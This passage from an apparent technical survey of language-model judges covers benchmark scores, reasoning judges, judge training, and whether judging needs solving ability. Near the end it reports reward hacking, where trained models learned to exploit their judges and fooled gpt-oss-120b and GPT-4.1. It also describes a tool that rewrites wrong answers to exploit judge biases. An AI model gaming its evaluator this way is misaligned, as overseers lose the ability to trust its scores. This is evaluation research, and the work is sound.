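| Reasoning | 54.08 | 66.33 | 79.59 | 89.80 |
| Mathematics | 75.00 | 66.07 | 85.71 | 87.50 |
| Coding | 59.52 | 64.29 | 85.71 | 100.00 |
| All pairs | 56.57 | 64.29 | 75.43 | 80.86 |

These models are old now, but the table is still the clearest record of how the scores rose. o3-mini judged 283 pairs correctly and GPT-4o judged 198. Of the difference of 85 pairs, 35 were in reasoning, 26 in knowledge, 17 in coding and 7 in maths. GPT-4o was already fairly good at the maths pairs, so there was less room for improvement.

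The categories are small, so a few pairs can change their percentages a lot. GPT-4o's score of 59.52% on the 42 coding pairs has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, compared with about five points for the full set. The ranking of judges seems more stable. When Tan and colleagues expanded the knowledge category from 154 pairs to 770, six judges kept the same order, although GPT-4o's score fell by four points.

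The perfect coding score is impressive, since o3-mini had to choose correctly with the answers in both orders. But *CodeJudgeBench* (2026) tested 26 judges on a wider range of coding tasks and found all of them sensitive to changes such as the order of the answers, so the score doesn't show that judging code is a solved problem.

### Why does knowledge stay lowest?

Of the 67 pairs that o3-mini still got wrong, 50 were in the knowledge category, most likely because longer reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned. A logic puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, so a judge can find the right answer by working carefully through the clues, but a legal question may depend on a rule that appears in neither the question nor the answers.

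The scores fit this explanation. With a medium amount of reasoning, o3-mini beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, by 20 points on the reasoning pairs but got exactly the same knowledge score. *RLBFF* reports the same pattern for two judges trained with the same method, one that gives a verdict immediately and one that writes out its reasoning first. The reasoning judge was ahead by 11 points on the reasoning pairs and by less than one point on knowledge. These two judges were built on different base models, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

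*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a cleaner comparison by switching reasoning on and off in the same models, three sizes of Qwen3 from 1.7B to 8B, on JudgeBench and two other benchmarks. Reasoning helped most in maths and coding, but it did little for knowledge questions and sometimes made verdicts worse. In the paper's case analysis, judges usually reached the same verdict with and without reasoning on questions of factual recall. The medical tests by Farrow and colleagues are consistent with this, since a weaker judge nearly caught up with a stronger one once its instructions included the relevant facts.

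Besides missing facts, another possible cause of the low scores is that judges lose credit when they reject a correct answer for its bad reasoning. MMLU-Pro questions are multiple choice with up to ten options, and an answer is checked automatically only for which option it picks, so it can be marked correct despite faulty working or a guess. JudgeBench may contain more of these answers than an ordinary test because it keeps only questions on which GPT-4o's answers varied. The coding pairs should have less of this problem, since a program is much less likely to pass a set of tests by luck.

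The label "knowledge" is also imprecise. The category has 11 pairs from each of 14 subjects, including mathematics and physics as well as law. Some pairs must depend more on calculation than on recall, which may be why reasoning models improved in this category at all.

### Is JudgeBench close to its ceiling?

Published scores have risen slowly since o3-mini. The top entry on the official leaderboard in late September 2025 was 80.9%, which appears to be the o3-mini result. The reasoning judge in *RLBFF*, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters trained further by reinforcement learning, reached 81.4%, a difference of two pairs. The *RLBFF* judge did better than o3-mini on knowledge, at 74.6%, and worse in the other three categories, but knowledge was still its lowest score.

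The highest figure from 2026 seems to be 87.38%, which *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) reports for Qwen3.5-35B, an open-weight model. The researchers had four models score answers from 1 to 10 and measured how often the resulting preference matched the correct one.

| Judge | Pairs judged correctly |
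|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | 69.83% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 75.81% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 82.70% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 87.38% |

These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because He and colleagues added 270 pairs generated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and appear to count any verdict that matches the correct preference, without requiring the judge to choose the same answer when the order is swapped. Within the table, the larger model did better in both families, but the smallest Qwen3.5 model beat a gpt-oss model 13 times its size. He and colleagues also tested splitting each judgment into weighted criteria and combining the result with the direct score. This raised gpt-oss 120B to about 82% but didn't help Qwen3.5 35B on the same scale.

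Published JudgeBench scores still leave room for improvement, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *JudgeBench* page, which covers 19 judges, lists the benchmark as unsaturated. The best judges are probably closer to the ceiling than these scores suggest, because results for the leading commercial models of 2026 don't appear to have been published. If a 9B open-weight model can reach 83% under the simpler scoring, much stronger models should be able to go higher. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) still cites older figures, describing JudgeBench as a test on which GPT-4o and the best reward models reach only about 64%.

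Even a perfect judge may score below 100%, because some labels may be wrong. If 5% were wrong, a perfect judge would score 95%, and a judge that scored higher would have to be repeating some of the errors. The extra check with GPT-4o-mini dealt with formatting, but it probably wouldn't have caught mistakes in the original question sets' answer keys. The coding labels look sound, since o3-mini agreed with all 42 of them in both orders. The knowledge labels don't have similar support, as the best published category scores on those pairs are about 75%. Some of the remaining 25% may be due to bad labels, but nobody can tell how much without an audit.

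Contamination could instead raise scores. The questions, paired answers and labels have been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training. A judge that remembers the right answer can choose correctly without finding the error in the wrong reply. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench are designed to limit contamination by adding new questions, but JudgeBench uses a fixed selection.

RewardBench, an earlier benchmark from 2024, includes pairs of right and wrong maths proofs and programs, and the best model scored as high as 97% on these. Tan and colleagues think this is probably because developers trained their reward models on the same public data. There is little sign that memorisation alone explains the gains on JudgeBench up to o3-mini. JudgeBench's knowledge questions come from MMLU-Pro, a fixed public set, so memorised answers should have helped most with those, yet the scores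 for reasoning and coding rose much more. That explanation is harder to rule out for models from 2026.

### One right answer among four

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) designed *RewardBench 2*, the successor to RewardBench, to limit contamination. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished requests that people typed into a chatbot, collected with their consent. The researchers checked all the prompts for overlap with 20 widely used benchmarks. Models that did well on the first RewardBench scored about 20 points lower on the new one.

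In most of RewardBench 2, a judge must pick the one right answer out of four, so random guessing earns 25%. Scores therefore look lower than they would on pairs. If a judge preferred the right answer to any single wrong one 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would pick the right answer out of four only about 73% of the time (0.9³ ≈ 0.73).

The benchmark has six parts. Factuality tests whether a judge notices false statements, some of which a model was asked to insert. Precise instruction following uses exact constraints, such as answering without the letter "u". Two more parts cover maths problems and safety, where a model should refuse some requests and fulfil others. In Focus, the wrong answers drift off topic. Ties uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It tests whether a judge ranks all the right answers above all the wrong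 ones without strongly favouring any one right answer.

The table compares the best reward model with three general-purpose models used as judges. Malik and colleagues tested the general-purpose models with two prompts and reported the better result. The average includes Ties, which the table doesn't show separately.

| Judge | Factuality | Maths | Precise instructions | Focus | Safety | Average |
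|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 84.6 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 98.4 | 96.7 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7 | 74.9 | 41.9 | 86.2 | 89.5 | 76.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 75.0 | 54.4 | 92.1 | 90.3 | 75.4 |

Judges score lowest on precise instructions, even though a short program can check whether an answer contains the letter "u". Claude Opus 4 picked the compliant answer 42% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The reward model leads Gemini 2.5 Pro mainly because it scored 18 points higher on Focus, while Gemini scored 12 points higher on maths. So the judge with the highest average isn't the best for every kind of error.

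All four are models from 2025, and the only newer scores available are for small judges. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tested judges with 4 to 8 billion parameters and reported average scores of roughly 48% to 56%, excluding Ties. The Skywork reward model is just as small, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

Label errors are a concern here too, especially in Factuality. Two language models judged each answer independently, and Malik and colleagues kept it only if both gave the same verdict. They spot-checked the results, but if both models accepted the same false claim, the benchmark would treat it as true, and a better judge that caught the error would be marked wrong. The labels for maths and precise instructions are safer. The researchers checked every maths item by hand, and the labels for precise instructions come from programs and manual checks.

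### Do high scores carry over to other pairs?

A judge's score on one set of answer pairs doesn't reliably predict its score on another. RM-Bench tests whether judges notice subtle differences in content. It has 1,327 prompts, each with three preferred and three rejected answers, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). *RLBFF* reports scores for several judges on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench. R3, a 14B judge, scored 84.9% on RM-Bench and 60.9% on JudgeBench. RM-R1, a 32B judge, scored 83.9% and 66.0%. Some of the drop is probably because JudgeBench requires judges to make the same choice in both answer orders, which also explained some of the drop for RewardAnything.

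Lai and colleagues made the JudgeBench pairs harder. Their tool has a language model rewrite the wrong answers to exploit a known bias of judges, while keeping the answers wrong. A judge then compares the pairs and explains its choices. The language model uses the explanations of the judge's mistakes to suggest other possible biases, and the tool tests each one on JudgeBench. It keeps a suspected bias if rewriting the wrong answers to exploit it raises the judge's error rate. One bias it found was a preference for new or unusual information.

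These rewrites raised the error rate of seven small open-weight judges on JudgeBench by an average of 6.9 points. The increase was largest in mathematics, at 11.1 points, where the judges had originally made the fewest mistakes. The wrong answers were still wrong after the rewrite, so some of the correct verdicts on the original maths pairs must have been fragile.

The researchers then used the tool to build JudgeBench-Pro, and both language models and people checked the items. Four of the five strong models they tested did no better than chance on it, and error rates were on average 25.9% higher than on JudgeBench. Guessing would produce a 50% error rate, so a higher rate means the judges tended to prefer the rewritten answers. JudgeBench-Pro provides little evidence of how often these models would miss ordinary wrong answers, which aren't written to exploit a judge's weaknesses. Its results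 are more relevant where a system is rewarded for pleasing its judge, such as when a model is trained on the judge's verdicts.

Judging agents is difficult in a different way, because the judge may have to decide whether an agent called the right software tool with the right inputs. *AgentJudgeBench* tested six judges on this, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the hardest requests, with no correct answer to consult, all six agreed with the benchmark's verdicts 77% to 82% of the time, regardless of their size. Asking them to reason step by step made almost no difference. *AgentJudgeBench* attributes this limit mainly to the difficulty of the tasks. Giving the judges the correct answer didn't always help. It lowered agreement by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, possibly because they then rejected valid solutions that differed from it.

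## Does training a judge to reason help, and how much?

Reasoning helps a judge most when the answers contain something to check. In small open-weight models, turning on the reasoning mode alone raised accuracy by about 20 points on pairs of maths and coding answers, but by less than four points on safety questions. Training a model specifically to judge can improve accuracy further, at least on answers that resemble its training examples. The results are less encouraging when developers use the judge to train other models, because its benchmark score does little to predict how reliable it will be in that role.

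### What counts as a reasoning judge?

Papers use the word "reasoning" for several practices. The simplest, which requires no training, is to ask an ordinary model to explain its verdict or work through the answers before choosing. Another is to switch on a model's reasoning mode, which makes it write long working before it replies. The developer has already trained the model to do this, mostly on problems with checkable answers. A third is to train the model as a judge, rewarding it for correct verdicts on other systems' answers instead of for correct solutions of its own.

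Prompting judges to reason, without training them to, has had small and uneven effects. GPT-4o's score on JudgeBench rose by about six points when its prompt told it to answer the question itself first. In Tan and colleagues' figures for each category, it judged 10 more pairs correctly in knowledge, six more in reasoning and five more in maths, but one fewer in coding. The extra working may not explain all of this gain, because the fuller prompt also allowed ties and the plain one didn't. With the fuller prompt, Mistral-7B called a tie in 618 of its 700 verdicts and scored slightly lower than with the plain one. *AgentJudgeBench* also found almost no benefit from asking judges to reason step by step.

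### Turning reasoning on and off in the same model

Qwen3 models can answer with or without a reasoning mode, which makes them useful for measuring its effect. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared the two modes in three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench. The benchmark's Chat Hard part has pairs of answers that differ subtly or in which the worse answer looks better, and its Reasoning part has maths and coding pairs. Each model judged every pair in both orders, with the same prompt in both modes. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its last column is the simple mean of RewardBench's four parts.

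| Model | Reasoning mode | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | Off | 64.0 | 44.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 | 51.9 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | On | 83.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 70.3 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Off | 86.5 | 46.6 | 71.6 | 65.8 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | On | 93.0 | 60.1 | 71.7 | 86.9 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | Off | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | On | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 |

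Reasoning raised the mean score by about ten points at every model size, but the models improved on different kinds of pairs. Much of the smallest model's gain came from ordinary chat pairs, many of which it got wrong without reasoning. The 4B model already handled those pairs well, and reasoning helped it with the hard ones instead. On Chat Hard, the 0.6B model gained only two points from reasoning and stayed below 50%, so a model apparently needs some ability before reasoning helps.

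Reasoning also changed some correct verdicts into wrong ones. On Chat Hard, the 4B model judged 22.5% of the pairs correctly only with reasoning and 4.0% correctly only without it. The figures were 16.6% and 1.7% on the maths and coding pairs, and 2.7% and 1.8% on ordinary chat, where reasoning gave a net gain of only 0.9 percentage points.

The gain from reasoning evidently depends on the kind of computation, not just the amount. Jayarao and colleagues compared reasoning with other ways of helping a non-reasoning judge. For the 4B model, aggregating several verdicts tripled the computation and raised the mean by only about one point. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt raised it by 4.5 points at about eight times the computation, while reasoning raised it by 10.5 points at 1.8 times the computation. On safety, however, a detailed scoring guide helped the two larger models more than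 reasoning did.

Better formatting doesn't explain the improvement either. The 4B model almost always gave its verdict in the required form, with or without reasoning. The 0.6B model in reasoning mode failed to do so on 14% of the maths and coding pairs, so its score may understate what it could recognise.

The pattern also held outside English. Reasoning raised the 4B model's average from 75.6% to 84.5% on a sample from a 23-language version of RewardBench. Scores improved by 20 points on maths and coding but did not improve on ordinary chat.

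Strong models have little room left to improve on RewardBench, so these results can't show what reasoning would add to a frontier judge. A pairwise test also can't reveal false alarms, because the judge must always pick one of the two answers as better. A judge that reasons at length might also find more imaginary faults in clean work, and only a test where the judge scores clean outputs one at a time would show this.

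The comparison by Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, found much the same division between tasks. When reasoning made a verdict worse, the judge had widened its evaluation to include considerations irrelevant to the question.

### When is reasoning worth its cost?

The two studies differ widely on how much reasoning adds to a judge's work. Jayarao and colleagues report that it multiplied the 4B model's computation by 1.5 on ordinary chat and by 2.5 on maths and coding. Zhang and colleagues counted tokens instead, and for the same model the ratio was 3.4 on a set of safety comparisons and 11.2 on a more general set. Much of the difference probably arises because Jayarao and colleagues include the computation spent reading the question and both answers, which a judge must do with or without reasoning. When the prompt is long and the verdict is a single letter, a judge that reasons can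 write many times more text while using only two or three times as much computation in total. The higher ratios are more relevant to a user who pays mainly for the text a model writes.

Reasoning doesn't help the judge on many pairs and hurts it on a few, so a developer could use it selectively. Zhang and colleagues trained a small router network to decide from the text of each pair whether the judge should reason. On pairs similar to the router's training data, this matched and often beat the accuracy of a judge that always reasoned, at about half the cost. It can be more accurate because it sometimes skips reasoning on pairs where reasoning would turn a correct verdict into a wrong one.

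Larger models had less to gain from choosing between the modes. Zhang and colleagues explain that larger judges are already more accurate without reasoning, so the choice matters for fewer pairs. Reasoning may still help large models, but it is risky to assume that a frontier judge would also gain ten points.

### How developers train a judge to reason

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, trained two Qwen2.5 models to judge by reinforcement learning. Each training example contains a question, two answers and a reference score from 1 to 10 for each answer. The method repeats a short cycle:

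1. The model writes several verdicts on the same pair of answers, each consisting of some reasoning followed by two scores.
2. A program compares the scores with the reference scores and gives each verdict a reward.
3. The program then works out how far each reward lies above or below the average for the group.
4. An update to the model makes the text of the above-average verdicts more likely in future and the text of the below-average verdicts less likely.

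The reward has four parts. A verdict earns 1 point for correct formatting. It earns 2 points if it puts the two answers in the right order and loses 1.5 if it doesn't. It earns 1 point if both scores match the reference exactly, or 0.6 if the order is right and the scores are off by no more than two points in total. It earns another 0.2 if the order is right and the gap between its scores is at least as wide as the reference gap.

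If *r* is a verdict's reward and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, the strength and direction of the update depend on

$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the reference scores are 8 and 5, and the model writes four correctly formatted verdicts:

| Scores given | Format | Order | Closeness | Gap | Reward *r* | *A* |
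|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 0.75 |
| 9 and 6 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.54 |
| 7 and 6 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 3.6 | 0.43 |
| 5 and 7 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.72 |

The update makes the reasoning behind the first three verdicts more likely and the reasoning behind the last much less likely. A large part of the method's appeal is that nobody has to write example reasoning for the judge to copy.

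But the program checks only the format and the scores, so it rewards a verdict that reaches the right scores for a bad reason as much as a sound one. It also depends on the quality of the reference scores, which came from GPT-4 in JudgeLRM. If GPT-4 missed a false date and scored the answer highly, the program would penalise a judge that caught the error. GPT-4-Turbo missed many planted errors in the FBI study, so this must happen fairly often.

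### What judge training adds

Chen and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning on the same training data, in which a model learns to imitate the labelled verdicts. They tested the models on PandaLM, a set of about 1,000 comparisons labelled by people. The 7B model matched the human labels 64% of the time before training, 74% after fine-tuning and 78% after reinforcement learning. For the 3B model, the figures were 69%, 71% and 78%. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger open-weight reasoning model, reached 79%.

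On a test labeled by GPT-4, as the training data was, reinforcement learning's advantage over fine-tuning shrank to less than two points for the 7B model and almost nothing for the 3B model. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the models to imitate GPT-4's judgments about as well as reinforcement learning did, but this was less useful for predicting people's judgments. Chen and colleagues also report larger gains in subject areas where more of the questions require reasoning, though that trend is based on only five areas.

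This comparison doesn't separate the effect of training the judge from the effect of having it write out its reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating the two in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They tested Qwen3-8B as a pairwise judge with and without reasoning, then trained both versions on preferences from gpt-oss-120b, which they treated as the "gold-standard" judge. The table shows how often each version agreed with gpt-oss-120b.

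| Qwen3-8B | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before judge training | 79.8% | 85.0% |
| After judge training | 90.0% | 94.8% |

Reasoning added about five points in both rows, and judge training added about ten in both columns, so each seems to help independently. However, the scores measure how often the judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on the kind of material used in training. Some of the ten points must come from learning that model's preferences rather than learning to notice errors.

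Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges improved mostly by learning to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. They then went through reinforcement learning similar to JudgeLRM's, but this mainly taught them to produce well-formed outputs. The share of malformed outputs, such as ones that repeated themselves without stopping, fell from 5 to 10% to less than 1%. JudgeLRM may have gained more from reinforcement learning because it started from Qwen2.5, which had no built-in reasoning mode and had more left to learn.

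### Why did earlier trained judges do so badly?

Researchers often trained judges before reasoning models existed, usually by fine-tuning a small model on human preferences or on GPT-4's verdicts. Most of these judges did badly on JudgeBench. Tan and colleagues scored each judge with the order-swapped rule from the previous section. In the table, "contradictions" is the share of pairs on which the judge changed its verdict when the order changed.

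| Judge | JudgeBench score | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| PandaLM 7B | 13.1% | 29.1% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 25.1% | 59.7% |
| JudgeLM 33B | 35.7% | 38.0% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 34.9% | 52.3% |
| Auto-J 13B | 36.6% | 43.7% |
| Skywork 8B | 53.4% | 18.9% |
| Skywork 70B | 57.4% | 18.3% |

Some of these low scores have little to do with recognising errors. PandaLM and JudgeLM can process only 2,048 tokens at once, and many JudgeBench pairs are longer, so Tan and colleagues cut off the beginnings of the answers. Of PandaLM's 700 verdicts, 479 were ties. One version of Prometheus 2 failed to produce a readable verdict more than 200 times, and some of its outputs were just "10/10" or "3".

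JudgeLM did well on a test that resembles its training data but poorly on a harder one. The 33B version agrees with GPT-4 on 89% of the examples in its own test set, but it scored 36% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions and longer answers. Tan and colleagues suspect that the preference data used to train such judges contained too few difficult examples to improve their reasoning.

Skywork's training worked better, raising Llama-3.1-8B from 40.9% to 53.4% and the 70B version from 52.3% to 57.4%. But much of the 8B model's gain seems to be in consistency between the two orders. When each order is counted separately, the Skywork judge was right in about 63% of its verdicts, compared with the 58.3% that Lai and colleagues found for the untrained Llama model. The improvement may be closer to five points than to 12.5, although the two tests weren't identical.

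The gain also varied greatly by category. After training, the 8B model improved by 29 points in maths but still got 14 of 42 coding pairs right, and the 70B model got slightly fewer coding pairs right than before. Reasoning models did far better on the coding pairs. DeepSeek-R1, which had no special training as a judge, scored 92.9% on coding and 73.1% overall. Learning to solve problems at length seems to have prepared it better for judging code than preference training prepared the Skywork models.

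RM-R1 and the reasoning judge from *RLBFF* are both about the size of JudgeLM 33B and did far better on JudgeBench, but their base models are also much more recent, so training methods can't explain all of the improvement. The two also scored 15 points apart, which shows that knowing a judge was trained to reason isn't enough to tell how good it is.

### Does more thinking keep helping?

OpenAI's o3-mini has low, medium and high reasoning settings, so the same model can be compared using different amounts of reasoning. Tan and colleagues report that it scored 70.57% on JudgeBench at the low setting, 76.57% at medium and 80.86% at high.

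| Category | Low | Medium | High | Pairs in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 97 | 96 | 104 | 154 |
| Reasoning | 68 | 85 | 88 | 98 |
| Mathematics | 47 | 48 | 49 | 56 |
| Coding | 35 | 39 | 42 | 42 |
| All pairs | 247 | 268 | 283 | 350 |

Going from low to medium added 21 pairs, 17 of them logic puzzles and other reasoning problems. Going from medium to high added another 15, eight of them in knowledge. The knowledge gain may come from the pairs that need calculation, or it may be chance, since eight is a small change out of 154 pairs.

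The overall scores show no sign of a ceiling, but they cover only three settings on one model from early 2025. Liu and colleagues provide a second series and also report the length of the reasoning. They trained three versions of Qwen3-8B to imitate gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort, and measured agreement with the gold-standard judge on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Effort | Average reasoning length | Agreement |
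|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 tokens | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 tokens | 86.0 |
| High | 982 tokens | 89.3 |

Each step made the reasoning nearly five times as long. The first added about six points and the second a little over three, so the gains were shrinking well before 1,000 tokens. The low-effort judge had about a quarter fewer training examples, which may exaggerate the first gain. The larger Qwen3-14B, trained as a judge but giving its score immediately, reached 87.8, ahead of the 8B judge with medium effort. A short stretch of reasoning is therefore not clearly a better choice for a developer than a larger model.

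Rewarding a judge for longer reasoning can also make it worse. When Chen and colleagues added a small reward for reasoning longer than 120 tokens to JudgeLRM's training, the 7B judge agreed with the human labels exactly as often as before, but its F1 score fell from 75.1 to 71.3. For each verdict, F1 combines the share of cases the judge finds with the share of its calls that are correct. This suggests that the judge became worse at the less common verdicts, probably ties, and better at the common ones.

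The router experiments also found that extra reasoning eventually stopped helping. With Qwen3-4B as the judge, Zhang and colleagues let the average cost rise to two, three and four times that of judging without reasoning, and accuracy was 85.5%, 86.7% and 86.7% respectively. Once the router had sent the most suitable pairs to the reasoning mode, sending more did not improve accuracy. None of these experiments used a frontier model, and extra reasoning may keep helping for longer with a stronger judge or a harder question.

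### What happens when a model trains against the judge?

Developers also use judges to train other models. The model being trained writes answers, the judge scores them, and training makes highly scored answers more likely. This tests a judge much harder than a benchmark does, because over thousands of attempts the model may learn to produce a kind of answer that the judge overrates, which researchers call reward hacking.

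Liu and colleagues tested whether models trained to score well with a reasoning judge learn to exploit it. They trained three small models against different judges for up to 1,200 steps, and had the gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b, score the results separately. Both scores should rise if the answers were improving, but only the training judge's score should rise if the model was exploiting that judge.

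With non-reasoning judges, the training scores climbed towards the maximum while the gold-standard scores fell. Larger judges delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. With reasoning judges that had learned from gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning, both scores kept rising. The judges' earlier agreement scores would not have predicted this difference.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold-standard judge | Gold-standard scores at the end of training |
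|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with scoring guides | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning from rewards alone | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning from rewards alone | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b, then rewards | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b, then rewards | 89.3 | High |

The two 4B judges differed by less than a point in agreement but led to opposite results. The judge with the highest agreement was among the failures. Agreement was measured on 738 ordinary answers, so it can't show how a judge will treat answers that no ordinary model would write.

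The reasoning judges also failed, despite their apparent success. Liu and colleagues read the answers of one of the highest-scoring models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and found that it had learned to exploit the judges instead of answering well. gpt-oss-120b also gave these answers high scores, and it still didn't detect the problem after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions several times to target it.

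GPT-4.1, which played no part in the training, was also fooled. As one of the standard judges for the widely used Arena-Hard benchmark, it preferred the small Llama's creative writing to that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. This put the small Llama above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. The two other small models scored lower on this benchmark, so the result depends partly on which model is trained.

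The reasoning judges were therefore better copies of gpt-oss-120b, including its weaknesses. A model that learned to get high scores from them also learned to get high scores from gpt-oss-120b, so nobody looking only at these three judges' scores would have noticed a problem.

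## Must a judge be able to solve the problem it is judging?

A judge can assess answers to a problem it can't solve, but it usually judges better when it can solve the problem. Models recognise many facts that they can't recall, and they catch careless mistakes in problems they might get wrong themselves. They do much worse with a well-argued wrong answer to a hard problem, because a judge that can't work out the right answer has little else to check it against.

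There is a good argument that checking should be easier than solving, since the checker already has a candidate answer. Finding the prime factors of a large number can take a computer a very long time, but checking proposed factors takes only a multiplication. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies this argument to reasoning. A solver has to discover a chain of deductions, while a checker only has to confirm that each step of a given chain follows.

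The opposing argument is that a judge mostly solves the problem again and compares its result with the given answer, so it fails where it would fail as a solver. A judge can't notice some errors unless it knows the right answer. For example, a wrong date in a biography may not contradict anything else in the text. Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench on this idea. They expected a model that only sometimes answers a question correctly to have trouble telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

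### Solving and judging the same questions

Tan and colleagues tested the link by having four models answer the JudgeBench questions themselves and comparing the results with the models' scores as judges. All figures are percentages.

| Model | All: solving | All: judging | Maths: solving | Maths: judging | Coding: solving | Coding: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.57 | 56.57 | 58.93 | 75.00 | 73.81 | 59.52 |
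| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.57 | 64.29 | 60.71 | 66.07 | 88.10 | 64.29 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.71 | 56.86 | 67.86 | 69.64 | 66.67 | 50.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.29 | 47.14 | 37.50 | 64.29 | 64.29 | 26.19 |

(The published table gives 63.27% for Llama's maths solving, but no whole number of correct answers out of 56 produces that figure. The paper seems to have swapped Llama's maths and reasoning scores, and the table above corrects this.)

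For three of the four models, the overall scores for solving and judging are within two points of each other. The gaps within categories are much larger. Every model judged better than it solved in maths, though Llama did so by a single question, and every model solved better than it judged in coding. Gemini solved 27 of the 42 coding problems but judged only 11 of the pairs correctly. The overall scores are close partly because these differences cancel out.

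Tan and colleagues suggest that logical errors are easier to spot in maths than in code. Another likely reason is that a judge's own solution is more useful in maths, where the judge can compare its final number with the two it has been given. Two correct programs may look very different, so a judge that has written a working program still has to trace through someone else's to check whether it works. These models are from 2024, and later models evidently can overcome the coding deficit, since o3-mini judged all 42 coding pairs correctly.

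The match also means less for GPT-4o than for the other models. JudgeBench keeps only questions that GPT-4o answered inconsistently, so the model's accuracy as a solver was bound to be somewhere in the middle. Nor do equal scores mean that the two tasks are equally hard, because a solver that guesses on a question with ten options is right 10% of the time, while a judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time on any single verdict.

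### A simple model of a judge that solves the problem again

A small calculation shows when judging should be no better than solving. The model below is an illustration and doesn't come from any of these studies. Suppose a judge solves the question correctly with probability *p* and then picks the answer that matches its own. When it gets the question wrong, its result matches the wrong answer in the pair with probability *w*, and it picks that one. If its result matches neither answer, it guesses. Its accuracy on a single verdict is then

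$$p + \frac{(1-p)(1-w)}{2}$$

If the judge solves 55% of the questions, its accuracy depends on *w* as follows:

| Chance that the judge's mistake matches the wrong answer (*w*) | Accuracy as a judge |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.55 |

Judging is much easier than solving when the judge's own mistakes never match the wrong answer it is shown, because it can guess on every question it can't solve and be right half the time. This advantage disappears if its mistakes always match, and the judge is then exactly as accurate as it is at solving. Plausible mistakes therefore reduce the judge's accuracy the most. If a question misleads most models into the same mistake, the judge will probably make it too and then take the wrong answer as confirmation of its own.

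JudgeBench's order-swapped scoring lowers the score further because it gives guesses less credit. Suppose the judge reaches the same solution in both orders. With *w* at 0.5, it scores 0.61 instead of 0.66 if it picks at random whenever neither answer matches its solution. If it always picks the first answer when it is unsure, it scores 0.55 whatever the value of *w*.

A judge can therefore score the same as a solver on JudgeBench even if it rarely makes the mistake in the wrong answer. Similar scores are consistent with judges solving the problem again, but they don't show how often judges' own mistakes mislead them. By the earlier rough estimate, GPT-4o was probably right in about two-thirds of its individual verdicts. That is well above its accuracy as a solver, so JudgeBench's scoring may hide a real advantage of judging over solving.

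### What happens when a model judges its own mistakes?

In this model, a judge should do worst on its own wrong answers, because those are the ones it is most likely to produce again. Tan and colleagues tested this by building a second set of 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers instead of GPT-4o's. Claude judged 64.3% of the GPT-4o pairs correctly, but 44.8% of the pairs built from its own answers.

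The new pairs were not much harder for other models. GPT-4o's score fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%, and it became the best judge of Claude's answers. The new set's larger share of knowledge questions explains almost none of Claude's drop, because Claude's earlier scores would still have averaged 63.8% with the new mix of categories.

Claude's score probably dropped for two reasons. The second set contains only questions that Claude sometimes gets wrong, so it could solve fewer of them. Claude had also written the wrong answers, so its mistakes as a judge were more likely to match them. The scores don't separate these two effects, and both would arise whenever a model checks its own work.

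GPT-4o, by contrast, did slightly better on its own pairs than on Claude's. Tan and colleagues think this is because Claude was the stronger reasoner, which made its right and wrong answers harder for every judge to tell apart.

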